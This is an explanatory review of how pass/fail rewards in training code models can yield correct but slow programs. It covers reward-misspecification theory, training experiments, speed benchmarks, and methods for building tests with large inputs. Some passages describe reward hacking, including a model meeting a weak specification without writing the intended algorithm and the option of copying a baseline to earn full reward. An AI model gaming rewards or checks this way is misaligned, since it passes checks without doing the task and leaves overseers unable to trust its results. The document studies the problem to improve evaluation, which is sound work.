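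Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus for the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose work is worthless to the homeowner without some courtesy and attention to detail, which no contract can measure. The contractor has a single pool of effort, so any bonus for finishing on time would draw attention away from these qualities entirely. A fixed wage does better, provided the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concludes that an employer can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by rewarding whatever measure of it exists or by weakening the reward for the tasks that compete with it.

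The distinction between competing and complementary tasks also applies to a model in training, so rewarding correctness makes programs slower only where correctness and speed compete. The fixed wage does not apply, because a model has no wage or dislike of effort, and it learns nothing when every program earns the same reward.

The nearest equivalent to weak incentives is a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helps protect speed but lowers the pass rate. In the earlier case, where the model can choose only between brute force and a clever method, brute force becomes 20 times as common at β = 0.1, and 79 per cent of programs pass. At β = 1, brute force becomes only 1.35 times as common, but the pass rate is 67 per cent. Unlike the contractor's client, the designer of a code reward also has the option of timing programs by computer and including the result in the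 reward.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang have proved that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must under-invest in the qualities those measurements omit. Under-investing means investing less than the ideal amount, so a model that rarely wrote fast programs before training is under-investing in speed even if it writes them just as often afterwards.

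### Classes of misspecified reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and sorted them into three classes:

- **Misweighting:** the reward includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- **Ontology:** the reward uses different quantities to capture the same concept, such as the average speed of traffic in place of commuting time.
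- **Scope:** the reward measures the right quantity over too small a domain, such as congestion on highways but not on local streets.

Pan and colleagues' examples suggest that leaving out running time is a problem of ontology, although it also looks like misweighting with a weight of zero. Their examples of ontology include a pandemic policy whose reward ignores political cost and an insulin controller whose reward ignores the cost of treatment. Both omissions lowered the true reward, as did three of the other seven flaws. If the tests contain only short inputs, scope fits as well, because the time limit measures speed only on those inputs. The choice of class matters because a problem of scope needs larger test inputs, while the other two classes need a separate term for running time.

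Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. If J is a policy's average reward, the proxy and the true reward are hackable when some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

With the values assumed earlier, a policy that always writes the fast correct program has a true reward of 1, one that always writes the slow correct program has 0.2, and one that always writes the wrong program has 0. Their pass/fail rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The pass/fail reward ties the first two policies but doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable among these three policies. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification.

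Real models write a mixture of programs, and the pass/fail reward can rank two mixtures in the opposite order from the true reward. A policy that writes the fast program 90 per cent of the time and the wrong one 10 per cent has a pass rate of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.9. A policy that always writes the slow program has a true reward of only 0.2, but the pass/fail reward ranks it higher because its pass rate is 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all mixtures are possible, a proxy is unhackable, meaning it never produces such a reversal, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

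Small speed gains can also add up over many problems. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and being fast adds 0.05. Over ten problems, solving all ten with slow programs is worth 10 and solving nine with fast programs is worth 9.45, so the pass/fail ranking is right. Over a thousand problems, solving all of them with slow programs is worth 1,000, but solving 999 with fast programs is worth about 1,049, so the pass/fail ranking is wrong.

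Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly.

### Gaming or an incomplete specification

Zheng and colleagues call slow but correct code a controlled form of reward hacking, which fits some broad definitions of the term. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, including behaviour that follows the scoring rules but is inconsistent with their purpose. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a similar term, "specification hacking", for programs that meet an overly weak formal specification. In one task, Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model earned the reward without writing the intended algorithm. Tests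 that ignore running time are similarly too weak.

Narrower definitions of reward hacking require more than an unintended result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* defines reward hacking as a rise in the reward while the true objective falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell distinguish reward hacking, which exploits loopholes in a reward, from negative side effects, which occur when designers leave out a feature that turns out to matter. Slow code fits their description of side effects better.

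Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking numerically. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and optimising the proxy must make the true reward lower than the base policy's. They add that mediocre output need not count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

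The example in the table is not hacking if the starting model is the base policy, because the true value rises from 0.16 to 0.40 with the penalty and to 0.20 without it. But a starting model that wrote 30 per cent slow correct programs and 25 per cent fast correct ones would have a true value of 0.31. If it were trained without a penalty, slow programs would still displace the fast ones and the true value would fall to 0.20, which counts as hacking.

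In discussing test-based pay for teachers, Holmström reports that investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools in Atlanta, where teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. He distinguishes this from the wider problem of teaching to the test, which involves no cheating. The memorising program is like the corrected answers, while the pairwise program is like a lesson that covers only the tested material.

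"Incomplete specification" describes most slow but correct code better than "gaming" does, because the program does the task and a faster one would have earned the same reward. "Gaming" still fits when a contest problem states a time limit but its tests are too small to enforce it. In both cases, the fix is to change what earns reward, which *AI Finds A Way* recommends for faulty reward signals.

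## Experiments on correctness-only training and speed

In theory, correctness-only training can leave the mix of fast and slow correct programs unchanged or shift it toward either kind. In two papers from July 2026, researchers trained models with a pass/fail reward and timed the programs the models wrote. Chambon and colleagues used contest problems, in which the model writes a program from a description. Jing and colleagues gave the model a working but slow program and asked for a faster one.

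### What p50, p30 and p10 measure

Chambon and colleagues trained on about 1,000 contest problems and tested on 302 others, with 20 programs per test problem. They timed each program on tests with large inputs and ranked it on every test against correct human submissions to the same problem. They then averaged each program's ranks and compared the result with the humans' averages to place the program on a leaderboard.

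A program counts towards p50, p30 or p10 if it is correct and ranks in the fastest 50, 30 or 10 per cent of the human solutions, respectively. The p100 score has no speed requirement, and a program that runs out of time on a large test can still count as correct. If 12 of the 20 programs for a problem are correct, with 5 in the fastest half and 2 in the fastest 30 per cent, the problem scores 60 per cent at p100, 25 at p50 and 10 at p30. The published figures are averages over all test problems.

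A wrong program fails at every level, so p50 can rise either because more programs are correct or because the correct ones are faster. Dividing p50 by p100 separates these effects by giving the share of correct programs that rank in the fastest half of the human leaderboard. If a model's correct programs had the same speed distribution as the human solutions, this share would be 50 per cent, and the corresponding shares for p30 and p10 would be 30 and 10 per cent.

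The table gives the results after 10,000 steps of correctness-only training on the problems' original tests. Qwen 2.5 is a family of general models from Alibaba, and CWM is a code model from Meta. 7B and 32B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 | Share of correct programs in the fastest half | In the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% | 41% | 18% |
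| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 39% | 17% |
| CWM 32B | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 3.3% | 44% | 20% |

Chambon and colleagues stress that the smallest model's score falls by almost 60 per cent between p100 and p50. Most of that fall comes from how the score is defined, because even a model exactly as fast as the human programmers would lose 50 per cent. That model would score 21.8 per cent at p50, and the smallest model scores 18.0 per cent. The smallest model is therefore 17 per cent below the score of a model as fast as the human programmers at p50, and this shortfall grows to 41 per cent at p30 and 56 per cent at p10, the stricter levels.

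The larger models write many more correct programs, but these are hardly faster relative to the human solutions. CWM 32B's solve rate is 26 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, while the share of its correct programs in the fastest half is only 3 points higher. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation* has a similar design and starts from almost the same score for Qwen 2.5 7B, 18.1 per cent.

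Given ten attempts per problem, the smallest model writes at least one program that meets the p50 standard on 41.1 per cent of problems. It can therefore write fast programs for more problems than its single-attempt score suggests, but correctness-only training has not made them its usual output.

Only some of the slow programs resemble the pairwise duplicate check, whose running time grows faster than necessary. Chambon and colleagues compared the fastest human solution to each problem with the fastest of 20 programs from the correctness-only CWM 32B, and had another language model classify the differences. In 22 per cent of the pairs it could classify, the human solution was faster and its running time grew more slowly with input size. Taking the fastest of 20 programs favours CWM, so its typical program may well do worse.

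### Speed from step 1,000 to step 10,000

Final scores alone do not show whether training made programs slower, because the model may have written slow programs before training. For Qwen 2.5 32B, Chambon and colleagues also report scores after 1,000 steps, which they use as the starting point because the model mostly learns its reasoning format before then.

| | p100 | p50 | p30 | Correct but outside the fastest half |
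|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 49.2% | 22.2% | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| Step 10,000 | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% | 33.7% |
| Change in percentage points | +5.6 | −1.1 | −1.3 | +6.7 |

Chambon and colleagues repeated training runs of Qwen 2.5 7B and CWM 32B to estimate how much scores vary by chance. After 10,000 steps, the 95 per cent margin for a single run was ±1.4 points at p50 for both models. At p30 it was ±1.1 for Qwen and ±1.5 for CWM, and at p100 it was ±1.4 for Qwen and ±1.1 for CWM. The margin for a difference between two scores is √2 times as large, because both scores contain error. That is about 2.0 points at p50, 1.6 to 2.1 at p30 and 1.6 to 2.0 at p100.

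By this standard, correctness rose and p50 and p30 stayed flat, since their drops of 1.1 and 1.3 points are within the margins. Chambon and colleagues suggest that with correctness-only training, the model "may even forget" some efficient programs it could write before, but these drops are too small to establish that.

These margins are only a rough guide to the 32B Qwen model, for which the paper gives none. They also describe finished runs, and scores earlier in training vary more. For CWM 32B after 5,000 steps, the margin at p50 was ±4.4 points.

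Correctness rose while p50 stayed flat, so the net gain in correct programs was entirely outside the fastest half, and correct programs became slower on average relative to the human solutions. The share of correct programs that ranked in the fastest half fell from 45 per cent at step 1,000 to 39 per cent at step 10,000. Had that share stayed the same, the gain in correctness would have raised p50 to 24.7 per cent. The actual score is 3.6 points lower, which is more than the margins explain unless the early scores were much noisier than the final ones.

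This differs from the model of training with a penalty for leaving the starting point, in which fast and slow correct programs become more common in the same proportion. The softmax model without a penalty correctly predicts a fall in the fast share, but too small a one. Starting from the averages at step 1,000, it lowers the fast share only from 45.1 to 44.7 per cent by the time 54.8 per cent of programs are correct. The rich-get-richer effect could be stronger than the model predicts if slow programs were much more common than fast ones on some problems, which the averages would not show.

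The newly solved problems might also be harder ones on which the model writes slower programs. The results for CWM 32B give this little support. After correctness-only training, 43 per cent of its correct programs on easy problems were in the fastest half, compared with 45 per cent on medium problems and 44 per cent on hard ones. Alternatively, slow methods might pass more often, so that training favours them. The published scores cannot confirm this because they do not include which methods the programs used.

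### Correctness-only training on requests for faster code

Jing and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on PerfCodeBench, a collection of tasks in C, C++, CUDA, Go, Java and Python. Each task comes with a correct but unoptimised baseline program and a faster reference solution by a human expert. The prompt contains the baseline and asks for a replacement that runs as fast as possible. One version received a reward only for passing the tests, while the other received a reward that also counted speed; the prompts, training tasks and starting model were the same. The researchers then evaluated both versions on 306 tasks from families absent from the training set, timing each program three times and taking the median.

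| Model | Tasks solved | Faster than the baseline | No faster | Share of correct programs no faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 (11.1%) | 25 | 9 | 26.5% |
| Correctness-only training | 153 (50.0%) | 97 | 56 | 36.6% |
| Training with a speed reward | 167 (54.6%) | 142 | 25 | 15.0% |

The two trained models solved similar numbers of tasks, but the correctness-only model was more than twice as likely to write a correct program that was no faster than the baseline. Both models solved 133 of the same tasks, so the difference does not come mainly from solving different tasks. All the models received the same explicit request for speed, so the request alone did not have the effect that the speed reward had.

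In this experiment, a model can also earn the full pass/fail reward without optimising anything. The prompt contains the correct baseline, so copying it with trivial changes passes the tests. A real attempt at optimisation risks introducing a bug and can't earn a higher reward. The earlier argument about brute force applies even more strongly here, because the safe method is already written.

A program counted as "no faster" than the baseline may be only slightly slower. The correctness-only model's program was only slightly slower on one Python task that extracts fields from JSON data. Timing noise alone could cause a copy of the baseline to be counted as either "faster" or "no faster."

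The comparison with the untrained model is weak evidence that correctness-only training made correct programs slower. The share of correct programs that were no faster rose from 26.5 to 36.6 per cent, but the two models solved different sets of tasks. The untrained model solved only 11 per cent of the tasks, probably the easier ones, where a faster program may also be easier to write. The correctness-only model solved more than four times as many, including tasks that the untrained model did not solve. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that both models solved.

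The samples are also small. The untrained model's figure is 9 programs out of 34, which gives a standard 95 per cent interval of about 15 to 43 per cent. The trained model's 36.6 per cent is well inside that range.

Correctness-only training raised the number of tasks with a correct program faster than the baseline from 25 to 97, because Qwen3-32B solved so many more tasks. On Chambon and colleagues' contest problems, the share of fast correct programs did not rise. The two models had very different starting points. Qwen3-32B began with a success rate of 11 per cent, and many of its failures were programs that did not compile or run, so learning to write valid code produced more fast programs as well as more slow ones. Qwen 2.5 32B, the model trained on the contest problems, was already correct about half the time at step 1,000.

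The 21.6-point gap between the two trained models is too large to explain by chance if the 306 tasks are independent. They are not entirely independent, because they belong to families of similar tasks, one with 19 members. Jing and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the result does not show how much the gap would vary between runs.

### Speed scores of released models

Released models also write correct but slow code. Chambon and colleagues cite Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which made correct changes on 81 per cent of the tasks in the SWE-fficiency benchmark but achieved only 4.1 per cent of the experts' speed-up.

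*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks from the history of nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas, where a human expert had made part of the library faster. The model receives the old code and a slow example of its use, and has to make that example faster without breaking the library's tests. The score for a task is the model's speed-up divided by the expert's, so a model that makes the code 1.2 times as fast where the expert made it 5 times as fast scores 0.24.

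The 4.1 per cent figure dates from the benchmark's release. In the 2026 conference version, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores 11.6 per cent and the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scores 22.5 per cent.

The overall score is low because Ma and colleagues combine the tasks with a harmonic mean, which gives the worst results the most weight. Neither figure therefore means that a typical change achieves a tenth or a fifth of the expert's speed-up. If a model equals the expert on nine tasks but doesn't speed up the code on a tenth, where the expert made it 100 times as fast, its scores are nine 1s and a 0.01, and their harmonic mean is 0.09. In the same version, 33 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's changes were correct and beat the expert's, and another 44 per cent made the code faster without beating the expert's. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52 per cent of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on 43 per cent, yet GPT-5.2's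 overall score was only 0.148.

Scores on such tasks have risen since. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists 0.348 for M3, a model that MiniMax released in June 2026. GSO, a similar benchmark described on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, also tests whether models can match speed-ups that programmers made in real software. An attempt succeeds if it passes the tests and reaches at least 95 per cent of the human speed-up. The best model solved under 5 per cent of the tasks when GSO came out in 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25 per cent, according to the winter update from GSO (2025).

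Jing and colleagues tested released models and their own models on the same 306 PerfCodeBench tasks. The last two columns of the table cover only correct programs.

| Model | Tasks solved | No faster than the baseline | At least as fast as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 19.2% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.0% | 17.6% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 13.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.8% | 24.0% | 44.3% |
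| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.6% | 13.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B after correctness-only training | 50.0% | 36.6% | 32.7% |

The models rank differently on correctness and speed. GPT-5.4 solves the most tasks, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct programs match the expert's speed more often. Correct programs from the Qwen model trained only for correctness fail to beat the baseline more often than those from any released model in the table, although each model's percentages cover a different set of solved tasks.

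Other benchmarks time programs that models write from scratch, which is closer to correctness-only training. EffiBench-X does this in six languages. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that models in EffiBench-X regularly write less efficient programs than human experts. The gap is smaller in Python, Ruby and JavaScript than in C++, Go and Java.

*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) collected correct data-science programs from 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, along with a human solution for each task. On the median task, the slowest correct program took 14.5 times as long as the fastest. On a tenth of the tasks, the ratio was at least 522. Each ratio compares the slowest and fastest of about 30 programs from strong and weak models, so it shows how widely speed can vary among programs that pass a correctness test rather than how slow a typical program is.

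The newest comparison, *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models from the autumn of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, in seven programming languages. It used 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode, chosen because accepted solutions to them differ widely in speed. Twelve models solved more than 90 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7 per cent. On average, the other models' correct programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's, and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on ten heavier computing tasks.

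Correctness scores on these LeetCode problems are now so high that they barely separate the best models, but speed still separates them. The differences in speed are modest compared with those on DSEffi-Bench, partly because Rua and colleagues compare averages instead of extremes. They also time only programs that LeetCode's judge has accepted, and the judge rejects programs that exceed its time limit. Many LeetCode test cases are small, which hides differences in how running time grows with input size. The ratios use another model as the baseline, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra compares with a skilled programmer.

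### Earlier benchmarks

Researchers had found the same gap before 2025. EffiBench compared generated solutions to LeetCode problems with efficient human ones. *Effi-Code* (2025) cites its finding that GPT-4-Turbo's programs took 1.69 times as long on average and 45 times as long in the worst case. Mercury weighted each correct program by its speed relative to human solutions and found scores well below the plain pass rate. PIE collected pairs of slow and fast versions of programs to study how models could learn to improve code. EvalPerf tested programs on computationally demanding inputs and found that "the scaling law fails to account for code efficiency" (quoted in *Beyond Passing Tests*). Larger models were more often correct but not reliably faster, much as in Chambon and colleagues' results. More recent benchmarks such as GSO and SWE-fficiency moved from single functions to whole software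 projects, as *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) describes.

### Why the scores of released models do not identify the cause

A released model's low speed score does not show that a pass/fail reward made its code slow. The benchmarks test finished models and do not record whether developers trained them only on correctness or also on speed.

Slow code has other plausible causes. GPT-4-Turbo appeared in 2023, before the wave of reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards, and its programs were already slower than human ones. Rua and colleagues point to the training data, since models learn from code written by programmers who rarely prioritized performance. A model trained mostly on simple, slow solutions may write them whatever reward it later receives.

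Lack of skill is another possible cause. In SWE-fficiency the model is told that speed is the goal and can time its changes, yet Ma and colleagues found that more than 68 per cent of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited. Models that fell short of the expert also tended to stop early, typically after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed. Training that gives no credit for further gains might produce a habit of stopping at the first working improvement, but the habit could equally come from poor estimates of how much improvement is possible.

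Rising scores are just as ambiguous. The increase on GSO from under 5 to 25 per cent could come from training on speed, better general programming ability or greater persistence on long tasks. GSO attributes it to the newer models exploring more and committing less to their first idea.

Jing and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by changing only the reward and keeping the model, problems and prompts fixed. In their experiment, adding speed to the reward made correct programs faster than correctness-only training did. This comparison doesn't show whether correctness-only training makes a model's programs slower than they were before, which requires timing the same model on the same problems at both points. The scores for Qwen 2.5 32B allow that comparison from step 1,000 onwards, but only for that model and one kind of problem.

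## Choosing tests that separate fast programs from slow ones

A reward, even one that measures running time directly, can separate fast programs from slow ones only if their times differ noticeably on some test inputs. Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a reward that gave correct programs more credit for a shorter average running time. With the contest problems' original tests, the model's p50 score was 18.0 or 18.9 per cent, depending on the reward formula, against 18.0 per cent for correctness-only training. With added tests, many of them on large inputs, the same rewards gave 21.2 and 21.7 per cent. Most of that gain came from the tests, since correctness-only training on them reached 20.6 per cent.

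### Short inputs in contest data

Code Contests, which DeepMind released in 2022 with its program-writing system AlphaCode, is a common source of training problems. DeepMind added generated tests to the contests' own public and private ones, but all three kinds are short. In the problems that Chambon and colleagues selected for training, the input and output of the median test together had 18 characters for public tests, 24 for private ones and 31 for generated ones. A list of about 15 one-digit numbers fits into 31 characters, and the pairwise duplicate check makes 105 comparisons on it. At the speed assumed earlier, these take a hundredth of a millisecond. The median test took 65 milliseconds, probably mostly to start Python, so the choice of method would hardly affect the measured time.

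The original tests also accepted some wrong programs. On a sample of 257 problems, an average of 8.3 per cent of the known wrong submissions passed all of them. But tests can also reject correct programs. Chambon and colleagues cite CodeContests+, a 2025 revision of the collection, which found more than 4,000 problems whose tests rejected nearly all correct submissions.

Adding tests does not help if all their inputs are small. CodeContests+ has fewer tests than the original collection but a much wider range of input sizes. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on each. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, 28.9 per cent of the programs from the model trained on the original collection ran out of time or memory, compared with 15.8 per cent from the model trained on CodeContests+.

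### Training with different caps on input length

To isolate the effect of input size, Zheng and colleagues trained separate models on the same problems and changed only which tests counted:

R_k = 1 if the program passes every test whose input is shorter than 10^k characters, and R_k = 0 otherwise

Five pass/fail rewards used k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a sixth counted every test. A program that earns the strictest reward also earns the other five, but a brute-force program may earn only the looser ones.

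The main experiments started from CWM 32B and covered three settings: reasoning and then writing a program, doing the same with the ability to run Python code, and working in a terminal. The researchers repeated the reasoning-only setting with Qwen 2.5 7B. They evaluated every model on LiveCodeBench with all the benchmark's tests, running each program on the inputs from smallest to largest and stopping at the first failure. The table shows how many programs from the 32B models exceeded a time or memory limit.

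| Longest input that counted in training | Reasoning only | With Python | With a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | 153 | 140 | 139 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 139 | 131 |
| 10,000 | 157 | 126 | 114 |
| 100,000 | 158 | 109 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 124 | 99 | 80 |
| No cap | 104 | 89 | 69 |

Larger training tests led to fewer slow programs in every setting. Without tools, however, the number stayed about the same until training included inputs longer than 100,000 characters. Moderately large inputs may therefore be too small to change what a model writes. Each count comes from a single version of each model, so small differences between rows mean little.

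Models that wrote fewer slow programs did not solve more problems. Zheng and colleagues repeated some of the reasoning-only runs three times. After 6,000 steps, the 32B models trained on inputs of up to 1,000 characters exceeded a limit in 17.3 per cent of attempts at hard problems, compared with 8.7 per cent for the models trained on all tests. But the models trained on all tests gave a wrong answer or crashed in 49.0 per cent of these attempts, compared with 37.5 per cent for the models trained on shorter inputs. Across problems of all difficulties, the models trained on shorter inputs solved 61.7 per cent and those trained on all tests solved 61.6 per cent.

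This is probably because a model trained on short inputs falls back on brute force when a problem is hard, while a model trained on long inputs tries a faster method and makes mistakes. Results for individual problems support this explanation. In 43.7 per cent of the cases where the model with the 100-character cap ran out of time or memory, the model trained on all tests gave a wrong answer or crashed.

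In one hard problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid, and the program must report the row where each comes to rest. The model trained on the shortest inputs solved it in all five attempts. In the attempt Zheng and colleagues print, it gave up on several shortcuts and simulated the fall row by row. The model trained on all tests tried a segment tree, a data structure for fast range queries, and gave wrong answers in all five attempts.

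The problem in this example allows grids of 200,000 by 200,000 cells. On the largest grid, moving one full-width bar from top to bottom would take the simulation 40 billion cell moves. The simulation passed anyway, so LiveCodeBench's tests for this problem probably include nothing close to the worst case. Chambon and colleagues found that the benchmark's tests are generally short. When they cut the time limit from 10 seconds to 2, the score of their Qwen 2.5 7B model trained only for correctness fell just slightly, from 44.2 to 42.0 per cent. With larger inputs, the evaluation would reject more brute-force programs, and the models trained on strict tests might then solve more problems than the others.

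The trade-off between speed and correctness appears on problems near the limit of a model's ability. It appeared only on LiveCodeBench's hard problems for the 32B model, but already on the medium ones for the 7B model.

### Whether the slow programs were correct

If many of the slow programs also contained hidden bugs, the apparent trade-off could come partly from how the researchers classified failures. When Zheng and colleagues reran these programs with a hundred times as much time, at most 40 per cent passed every test, 42 to 68 per cent still ran out of time, and 5 to 14 per cent ran out of memory. For programs that the rerun left unresolved, the researchers asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet several times whether the method was correct, took the majority answer, and reviewed disagreements by hand.

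Together, the two checks reclassified 5 to 32 per cent of the supposedly slow programs as wrong. The trade-off remained, and the ranking of the models did not change. The evidence that the slow programs were correct is still uneven, because only a minority passed all the tests, and for most of the rest it depends on a language model's judgement.

### Attempts to avoid the trade-off

Partial credit did not help. Zheng and colleagues gave a program one-sixth of the reward for passing the tests with inputs of up to 100 characters, two-sixths for passing those with inputs of up to 1,000, and so on. This reward is the average of the six pass/fail rewards, so it contains no information about a program that those six do not. The resulting model made the same trade-off between slow and wrong programs as the models in the main series.

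Telling the model how its program had failed worked slightly better. The researchers added training prompts that contained a failed program and a summary of its errors and time-outs. The 32B reasoning model trained this way solved 62.6 per cent of all problems, against 61.2 per cent for a control model that received extra attempts without the summary. On hard problems the two models scored almost the same, at 30.9 and 30.8 per cent, and the gains in other settings were smaller or less consistent.

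Another method changes the model after training. It uses one model trained with a loose reward and one trained with a strict reward, both from the same starting point, and computes each weight of a new model as

new weight = loose weight + α × (strict weight − loose weight)

Setting α = 0 gives the loose model, and α = 1 gives the strict one. Values in between mix the two, and values above 1 continue past the strict model in the same direction. For example, a weight that is 0.30 in the loose model and 0.32 in the strict one becomes 0.34 at α = 2.

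As α rose, even beyond 1, fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues compared the α = 2 model with the strict model on the 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, timing the programs on the five largest tests. The α = 2 model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (95 per cent interval 1.04 to 1.27), and 1.30 times as fast on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second. A language model that compared the code attributed 48 per cent of the clear improvements to a better algorithm or data structure, and 33 per cent to faster input and output or other constant-factor savings.

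The average gain is small compared with what a better growth rate can bring, and it leaves out problems that only one of the models solved. The share of hard problems solved stayed about the same from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5. It fell outside that range, mostly because the model reached its output limit before giving a usable answer. For the 7B model, the share held steady over a narrower range. Changing α also changes which problems the model solves, with 47 per cent of the hard problems solvable at some values but not at others. The extrapolation needs no training, but it needs both trained models, and each 32B reasoning-only run occupied 256 processors for about 44 hours.

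### Building tests with large inputs

All of these methods need large tests to begin with. Chambon and colleagues built them for Code Contests and called the result DMC-Optim. They worked in four steps:

1. **Select problems with reliable solutions.** They removed problems that also appear in evaluation benchmarks, kept those with both correct and wrong Python submissions, and reran the submissions to confirm their labels. Of 12,275 problems, 3,928 remained.
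2. **Generate inputs.** CWM 32B received each problem with one correct human solution and wrote a program that produces random valid inputs. It wrote ten such generators per problem, and each produced 15 inputs. One round asked for small inputs and edge cases to test correctness, and a later round asked for large inputs to test speed.
3. **Find the expected outputs.** The researchers ran up to ten correct human solutions on each set of 15 inputs. They kept the set only if at least two solutions agreed on every output, so no expected answer came from a language model.
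4. **Remove faulty material.** They discarded unreliable tests, then solutions whose labels the remaining tests contradicted, and then whole problems that were still ambiguous.

The last step is difficult because a supposedly correct solution may fail a new test when the input breaks the problem's rules, when the solution has a bug that the old tests missed, or when the problem allows more than one right answer. In one problem, the new tests rejected all 26 wrong submissions that had passed the old tests and only three solutions labelled correct, which did turn out to have bugs. In another, the generated inputs were so demanding that 88 per cent of the correct solutions failed, mostly by running out of time.

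Correctness tests and speed tests need different limits on time-outs. Chambon and colleagues removed a correctness test if more than 20 per cent of the correct solutions timed out on it. For a speed test they allowed up to 90 per cent, because a test on which some correct solutions time out can separate fast programs from slow ones. They dropped problems that lost more than a quarter of their correct solutions. In the correctness round, they also dropped problems for which more than 5 per cent of the wrong solutions still passed.

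This left 2,723 problems. The two rounds had generated about 430,000 correctness tests and 353,000 speed tests before the filtering.

### Selecting problems on which running time varies

Some problems can't produce slow tests, for instance because their rules allow only small inputs. To find the useful ones, Chambon and colleagues averaged the running times of the correct human solutions on each speed test and measured how much these averages differed from test to test:

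spread = (upper quartile − lower quartile) / median

A problem qualified if the spread was at least 0.3. For example, quartiles of 0.08 and 0.15 seconds with a median of 0.10 give a spread of 0.7. Of the 2,723 problems, 1,302 qualified, and the experiments described earlier used 1,000 of these for training and 302 for testing. In a check on 2,423 of the problems, the speed tests met the threshold for 48.2 per cent, while each of the three kinds of original test met it for at most 3.8 per cent.

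On the training problems, the mean running time was 0.088 seconds for the original tests and 0.334 seconds for the speed tests. The share of tests that took more than a second rose from 0.4 to 6.9 per cent, but the median running time rose only from 0.065 to 0.099 seconds. So even in DMC-Optim, a minority of tests provides most of the information about speed.

The rule compares tests rather than solutions. Chambon and colleagues chose this because the variation among human solutions depends on who happened to submit them. But a large spread shows only that some tests need more work than others. Those tests might slow every plausible program by the same factor, which would not help separate fast programs from slow ones. The rule could also reject a good set of tests. If every test for the duplicates task were a list of a million items, the spread would be close to zero, yet the two programs'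 running times would differ by hours on each test. This second problem matters less for DMC-Optim, whose generators mix large inputs with small ones.

Training results suggest that selecting problems this way is useful. When the reward ranked programs by measured running time, training on non-qualifying problems instead of qualifying ones lowered the p30 score by 43.5 per cent after 5,000 steps.

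### Setting the time limit

Even with large inputs, a test needs a time limit that slow programs exceed. Chambon and colleagues tried several ways to set this limit when training Qwen 2.5 7B. Some runs used the same fixed limit for every speed test. Others set each test's limit to the slowest time among the fastest 80, 50 or 20 per cent of human solutions. A third group of runs kept only the tests that human solutions finished within a certain average time, and used a matching limit. The table shows the results after 10,000 steps.

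| Tests and limit | Correct (p100) | Correct and in the fastest half (p50) | Share of correct programs in the fastest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 41% |
| Added tests, no special limit | 46.9% | 20.6% | 44% |
| Fixed limit of 2 seconds | 46.6% | 22.1% | 47% |
| Fixed limit of 0.5 seconds | 47.3% | 29.4% | 62% |
| Limit from the best 80% of human solutions | 45.0% | 29.3% | 65% |
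| Limit from the best 50% | 45.7% | 23.6% | 52% |
| Limit from the best 20% | 39.2% | 26.6% | 68% |
| Only tests averaging under 0.1 seconds | 46.7% | 20.2% | 43% |
| Only tests averaging under 2 seconds | 46.9% | 29.2% | 62% |

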